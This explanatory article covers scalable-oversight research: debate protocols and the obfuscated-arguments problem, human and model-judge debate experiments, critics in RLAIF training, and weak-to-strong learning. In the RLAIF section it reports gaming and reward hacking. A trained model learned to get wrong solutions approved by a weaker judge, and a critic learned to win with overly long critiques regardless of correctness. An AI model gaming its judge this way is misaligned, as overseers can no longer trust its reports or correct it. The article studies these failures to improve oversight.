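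Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the error, so the flawed argument will pass the check 98% of the time. A sound argument will always pass. In both cases, one debater insists that there is a flaw somewhere but cannot locate it.

The objection matters most when a system's answer comes from long experience instead of explicit reasoning. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can help a judge assess arguments they couldn't assess alone, but perhaps only arguments small enough for somebody to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

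Theorists have since looked for rules that favour the honest side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the debater with the right answer can win with only limited computation. But someone must still be able to produce the argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form may be far too long to write out, even if another AI could follow a short version.

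In a later protocol, prover–estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the process repeats with that claim. An honest estimator who suspects a hidden flaw no longer has to locate it and can instead spread the doubt over all the smaller claims. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents recursive debates like this as a way to judge more complex problems. The protocol's guarantee holds only if small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer, and nobody has shown how many real arguments meet that condition.

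### Debates before human judges

In early experiments, debate helped judges who couldn't see the story that the debaters were able to read, partly because the debaters could quote it. Results were mixed when judges could see all the evidence themselves, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

In the newest human experiment, by Carro and colleagues, 507 non-experts each judged two competing statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general subject. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Another group read the case for one statement from a single copy, which argued for the wrong statement half the time. Researchers call this second arrangement consultancy, and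 it resembles the ordinary case of a user reading one model's answer.

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. The table shows how often each judge chose the right statement:

| Judge and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
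| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read debates was statistically significant but smaller than it looks, because that group started well below the 50% that guessing would give and finished only about nine points ahead of the consultancy group. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference could be due to chance. People were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. Combining their verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting them talk it over did not help.

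The model judges had less room to improve because most could already answer many of the questions. Debate made Gemma, a very small model, a much worse judge, so a company that replaces human judges with cheap models may lose the benefit of debate.

### When a critic helps

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate if researchers order the consultant to defend wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model instead answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its own answer. In the debates, a second model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right, and a program supplied the ground truth.

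In three of the five combinations of models that Elasky and colleagues tried, the critic reduced the judges' rate of false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed false rejections. The critic didn't help in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a critic helps by giving the judge something to verify, such as an input on which a program fails. One critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

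These experiments test debate on finished models, but models in training also adapt to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to get wrong ones approved, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

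Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

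The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which prevented this but also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge. They think a critic will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system became more capable relative to its overseer.

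### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training uses verdicts that contain errors, with the aim that a stronger model will still learn the task correctly. A weak model labels a set of examples, and a strong model trains on those labels. If the weak model's mistakes are scattered and the strong model has already learned a good deal about the subject, the strong model may learn the general pattern without reproducing many of the mistakes. If the mistakes are systematic, it may learn them too.

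Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered,

(S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct ones. If W is 60%, C is 90% and S is 81%, the strong model has recovered 70% of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents reached a score of 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. That score means the strong model learned almost as much from the weak labels as it would have from correct ones.

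The agents could make this much progress because the researchers had the correct labels and could score every attempt against them. A developer who needs weak-to-strong training for work that nobody can check would not have C and could not reliably measure S. They would have to assume that a method tuned on questions with known answers also works on questions without known answers, where the teacher's errors may follow a different pattern.
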